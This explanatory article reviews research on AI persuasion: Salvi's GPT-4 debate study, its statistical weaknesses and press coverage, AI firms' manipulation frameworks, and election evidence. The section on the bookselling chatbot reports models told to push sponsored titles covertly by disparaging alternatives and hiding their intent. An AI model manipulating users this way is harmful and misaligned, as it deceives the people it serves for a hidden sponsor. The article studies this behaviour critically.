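Salvi's prompts may also be part of the explanation, since only the personalized version included an instruction to persuade the opponent. The *Levers* models had instructions to persuade whether or not they received personal data. No study has directly tested any of these explanations.

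Chance could explain the whole conflict. In Salvi's experiment, personalized GPT-4 shifted opinions about 0.16 points further on average than the ordinary version on the 1-to-5 scale, equivalent to about 4 points on a 0-to-100 scale. That is nearly ten times the average benefit of 0.43 points in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. But with 150 people in each group, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the two results are compatible. Salvi would have needed tens of thousands of people in each group to reliably detect a benefit of 0.43 points. An experiment of his size can produce a statistically significant result only when the estimate is large, so if the true effect is small, any significant estimate will greatly exaggerate it.

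Repeating the experiment would help show whether that happened here, but nobody appears to have published a direct replication or an independent reanalysis of the data.

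## What did Salvi and his coauthors warn of, and how was the warning received?

Salvi and his coauthors warned that language models could make it easy to run persuasion campaigns in which every reader gets a different argument. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* builds the warning roughly like this:

1. Six demographic facts and a simple prompt were enough to make GPT-4 more persuasive than a human opponent.
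2. AI systems can infer far more than six facts about people from their activity online.
3. With that information, and with better prompts or extra training, a model would persuade people even more.
4. A model can write a separate message for each person very cheaply.
5. Malicious actors could therefore use chatbots for large disinformation campaigns, with stronger effects than the experiment found.

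The experiment tested only the claim about the six facts, and it tested that only in part. GPT-4 did beat human opponents when it had the facts, but the evidence that the facts made the difference is weak. In their correction of September 2026, Salvi and colleagues advise "caution in attributing the observed advantage exclusively to personalization". They still call the effect "particularly remarkable" given how little information GPT-4 had, but that reasoning holds only if the information produced the effect.

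The preprint bases the claim about inference on other people's research, citing studies in which computer models worked out personal attributes from Facebook likes, Reddit and Twitter posts, pictures people liked on Flickr, and credit card spending. But more personal information doesn't necessarily make a model more persuasive. In the largest test so far, giving models people's own reasons for their views increased persuasion by less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

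Even when a language model writes the messages cheaply, a campaign still has to pay to reach voters. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that includes this cost. They put persuasion by language model at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful to a campaign, but much smaller than the near-zero price of the text would suggest.

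Applying the results to real campaigns is pure extrapolation, as Salvi and his coauthors partly acknowledge. In the preprint, they write that it is "not entirely clear" how the results would carry over to social networks, where conversations have no fixed rounds, and in the journal article they call the experiment a proof of concept.

### What they told the press

Salvi told Dolan in an interview to imagine "armies of bots microtargeting undecided voters" with political stories that feel authentic. He also said that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality", but that it was an open question whether GPT-4 could do as well in ordinary online arguments. The experiment supports the claim of superhuman persuasiveness only for short, structured debates with ordinary people.

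Salvi conceded to Dolan that there was no evidence that AI had played a significant role in the 2024 elections, which were held in at least 76 countries. He added that such influence would be hard to trace and nearly impossible to debunk in real time.

Before that year's US election, West made a bolder comparison, telling EPFL that connecting Facebook likes to a language model would be "Cambridge Analytica on steroids". Cambridge Analytica was a British consulting firm notorious for using data from millions of Facebook users in political campaigns. The experiment used no Facebook data, so West was making a prediction about a different system. West also said that people would certainly use language models to try to swing the election, a much safer claim because it is only about attempts.

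Salvi hopes to put the same ability to good use. He told Dolan it could help encourage people to exercise or eat less high-emission meat, weaken belief in conspiracy theories, and calm hostile exchanges online before they escalate.

### The remedies they proposed

In the preprint, Salvi and his coauthors ask online platforms to take the threat seriously and do more to counter persuasion by language models, but they don't specify how. One obvious measure would be to detect AI-written posts. Three quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 recognized it as an AI, but the researchers had confined it to one or two formal sentences at a time. A campaign could instruct its bots to write more like people.

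The other, more specific proposal is to have language models write personalized replies to disinformation, aimed at bystanders who might otherwise believe it. In FBK's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) now more persuasive than humans in debates?* (2025), Gallotti said that FBK was pursuing this in a project called AI4TRUST, and that conversations with AI had reduced conspiracy beliefs in early results.

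Those results suggest that AI can correct false beliefs in people who agree to a conversation. People scrolling past would be harder to reach, and the replies would have to compete with the disinformation for their attention. Tailoring the replies to each person may also add little, for the same reasons that it may add little to the disinformation.

### How journalists and other experts responded

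The study received wide press coverage, much of it alarmed. Ticong (2025) attributes the quoted phrase in the headline *'Fascinating and Terrifying': AI Wins 64% of Online Arguments Compared to Humans* to researchers. Ticong also writes that GPT-4 won 64% of debates and was "81% more likely" to shift opinions, two common misreadings of the numbers. Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* took the study as evidence of debating skill, though nobody in the study judged who argued better.

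The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, also lists the study in its public monitor of AI incidents. The entry, *AI Language Models Proven More Persuasive Than Humans in Online Debates*, classes it as a hazard instead of an incident, because the harms are plausible but nobody has reported any. An AI wrote the entry, and the page carries a notice that the text should not be taken as the OECD's view. The entry describes language models as significantly more persuasive than people, "especially" with personal data, but in the study GPT-4 had no significant advantage without that data.

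Three academics reacted to the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *In online debates, GPT-4 can be more persuasive than humans* (2025). Carlos Carrasco-Farré, of Toulouse Business School, was the most convinced. He thought the study confirmed "with solid data" that people could use systems like GPT-4 to manipulate and polarize, and that the findings would extend to countries such as Spain. He suggested it might be time to control algorithmic persuasion, as governments had regulated targeted advertising.

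David Losada, a computer scientist at the research center CiTIUS, was more cautious. He pointed to the rigid format and the unrepresentative participants, and called for experiments in other languages and countries. He also doubted that a real campaign could easily obtain facts such as someone's ethnicity or political affiliation. The preprint argues that a campaign might infer them. The objection also matters less because the evidence that personalization helps is weak, so a campaign may not need personal data to persuade people with AI.

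Josep Curto, of the Open University of Catalonia, wanted tests of other companies' models, which other researchers have since run. He also wanted to know what happens when a model gathers information about the user during the conversation, which he considered the usual situation. He worried about persuasion combined with flattery, since OpenAI had recently withdrawn a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users too much.

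### A chatbot that sells books

Salvi next warned about shopping assistants with hidden sponsors. In early 2026, he and his colleagues asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles and told them they would receive it afterwards. Some used an ordinary search page. Others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The software randomly made one in five of the displayed books "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

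The shop had five versions. The last column of the table gives the average share of the books people named as promoted that really were promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias was counted as zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
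| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chat format by itself made little difference. Sponsored books did no better than chance on the search page, and only slightly better when the chatbot merely put them first. They did much better when the researchers told the model to persuade, and the researchers found no significant differences between the five models.

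The models did much of their persuading by talking down the unsponsored books. They added caveats and warnings to the descriptions, or kept them flat and brief. These two tactics predicted a sponsored choice better than any form of praise for the sponsored books, although tailoring the pitch to the reader also predicted one. The researchers didn't vary the tactics themselves, so these are correlations.

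Labels are the standard remedy for hidden advertising, and Salvi and his colleagues had predicted that they would work. With labels, sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The published standard errors imply a margin of about 7 points either way, so labels might reduce sponsored choices by as much as 12 points. The comparison is also slightly less reliable because the labeled version ran about two weeks after the unlabeled one. Even a 12-point drop would leave the chatbot far more effective than the search page at getting people to choose sponsored products.

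When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, it toned down its tactics and persuaded fewer people, but still nearly twice as many as the search page did. Only 14.6% of participants reported noticing any bias. A company that wanted to avoid complaints might accept persuading fewer people if fewer of them noticed the bias.

Salvi and his colleagues argue that the models really convinced people, because those who had used a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered $1 instead. This is thin evidence, since more than 60% of people in every version took the dollar, even though the average book in the catalog cost $7.40. Most participants evidently didn't care much which book they got, which made them easier to steer. Once participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the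 three persuasion versions and hardly changed in the search page version.

The shopping experiment still fills two gaps in the debate study, because it measured what people chose instead of what they said they believed, and its persuader had a concealed motive. Salvi and his colleagues suggest going further than labels, for example by separating recommendations from commercial goals, having outsiders audit a chatbot's instructions, and restricting the tactics it may use. They also suggest that companies or others could use the same persuasive ability for political microtargeting or health misinformation, but they tested it only on books.

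### Persuasion in AI companies' safety rules

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model, but they disagree about whether to include persuasion.

OpenAI used to track persuasion, but stopped in April 2025, a year after Salvi's preprint and a month before the journal article. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI concluded that persuasion doesn't fit this definition and that many of its risks need solutions across society. The company still bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and still investigates influence operations. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI appeared to be changing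 its approach and might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

The definition largely determines the outcome. Most people would consider a manipulated election a serious harm, but it wouldn't count unless it led to mass casualties or enormous losses. OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention Salvi's experiment or depend on whether AI can be more persuasive than people.

Manipulation does appear in a second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with a California law on advanced AI and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can use the code to show that they follow the EU's AI Act. Harmful manipulation is one of the framework's four risk categories, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The category includes influence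 operations and election interference.

But OpenAI has defined levels of increasing danger for each of the other three and none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring a model after release works better for manipulation than testing it beforehand. This argument has some merit, because the harm depends heavily on who uses the model and whom they can reach. But monitoring can't reveal much about models that people run on their own computers.

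Google has moved towards testing for harmful manipulation, which it added to its framework in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google told Axios that its new tests included human participants. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps manipulation as one of three areas of misuse and sets a "critical capability level" for it, the level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm if Google took no precautions. Google DeepMind (2026) also calls this level exploratory. Its own experiments compare people who talk to a model with people who don't, and measure how often the model tries to manipulate and how well it succeeds.

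These frameworks are about manipulation, which is not quite what Salvi's debates measured. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets around their judgment by deceiving them. GPT-4 mostly offered reasons, although it concealed that it was an AI and had personal data. The bookselling chatbot that hid its intent is a much clearer case of manipulation.

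### Where is the influence?

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) found no visible effects of AI persuasion in the US midterm elections of November 2026, though there should be some by now if AI persuades so well. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that, yet they lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them.

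Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on them, in 2024, covered five operations. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Tadepalli and Simon both attribute the failure to a lack of attention. Unlike participants in experiments, most people online haven't agreed to read what the AI writes. A lack of persuasive skill can't explain the failure, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers.

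The argument about attention is convincing, but the election results are weak evidence for it. Most of the money went to advertisements, while the experiments that worry people involve conversations. Election results also have too many other causes to reveal a small effect. If the texting chatbot had moved everyone who replied by 10 points on a 100-point scale, a very good result in an experiment, the average shift among all the voters it contacted would be 0.17 points, which no poll could detect. A shift that small would also rarely matter, which supports Tadepalli's main point.

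Experiments during real campaigns show that AI can affect voting preferences when people do pay attention. Scientific American reported on one in which chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They moved people's preferences by a couple of percentage points, which David Rand, one of the researchers, called "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. Many participants still felt persuaded a month later. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, which partly answers Losada's question about other countries. However, the researchers had recruited the participants to talk to a chatbot.

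Salvi's point that AI influence is hard to trace could explain why nobody has found much, but it isn't evidence that the influence exists. A better reply is that people increasingly seek out AI. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out cases such as an AI that controls a platform's recommendations, and the shopping experiment resembles such a case. Its chatbot didn't have to compete for attention, because people had come to it for advice. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 45% of US consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products, and report that major companies are experimenting with sponsored content in chatbots.

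The lack of attention is therefore a good reason to doubt the "armies of bots", but it offers little protection against an assistant that people already consult. How far such an assistant could move votes is unknown. Voters usually start with an opinion and hear from many other sources, whereas Salvi's shoppers chose among books that most of them would have given up for a dollar.
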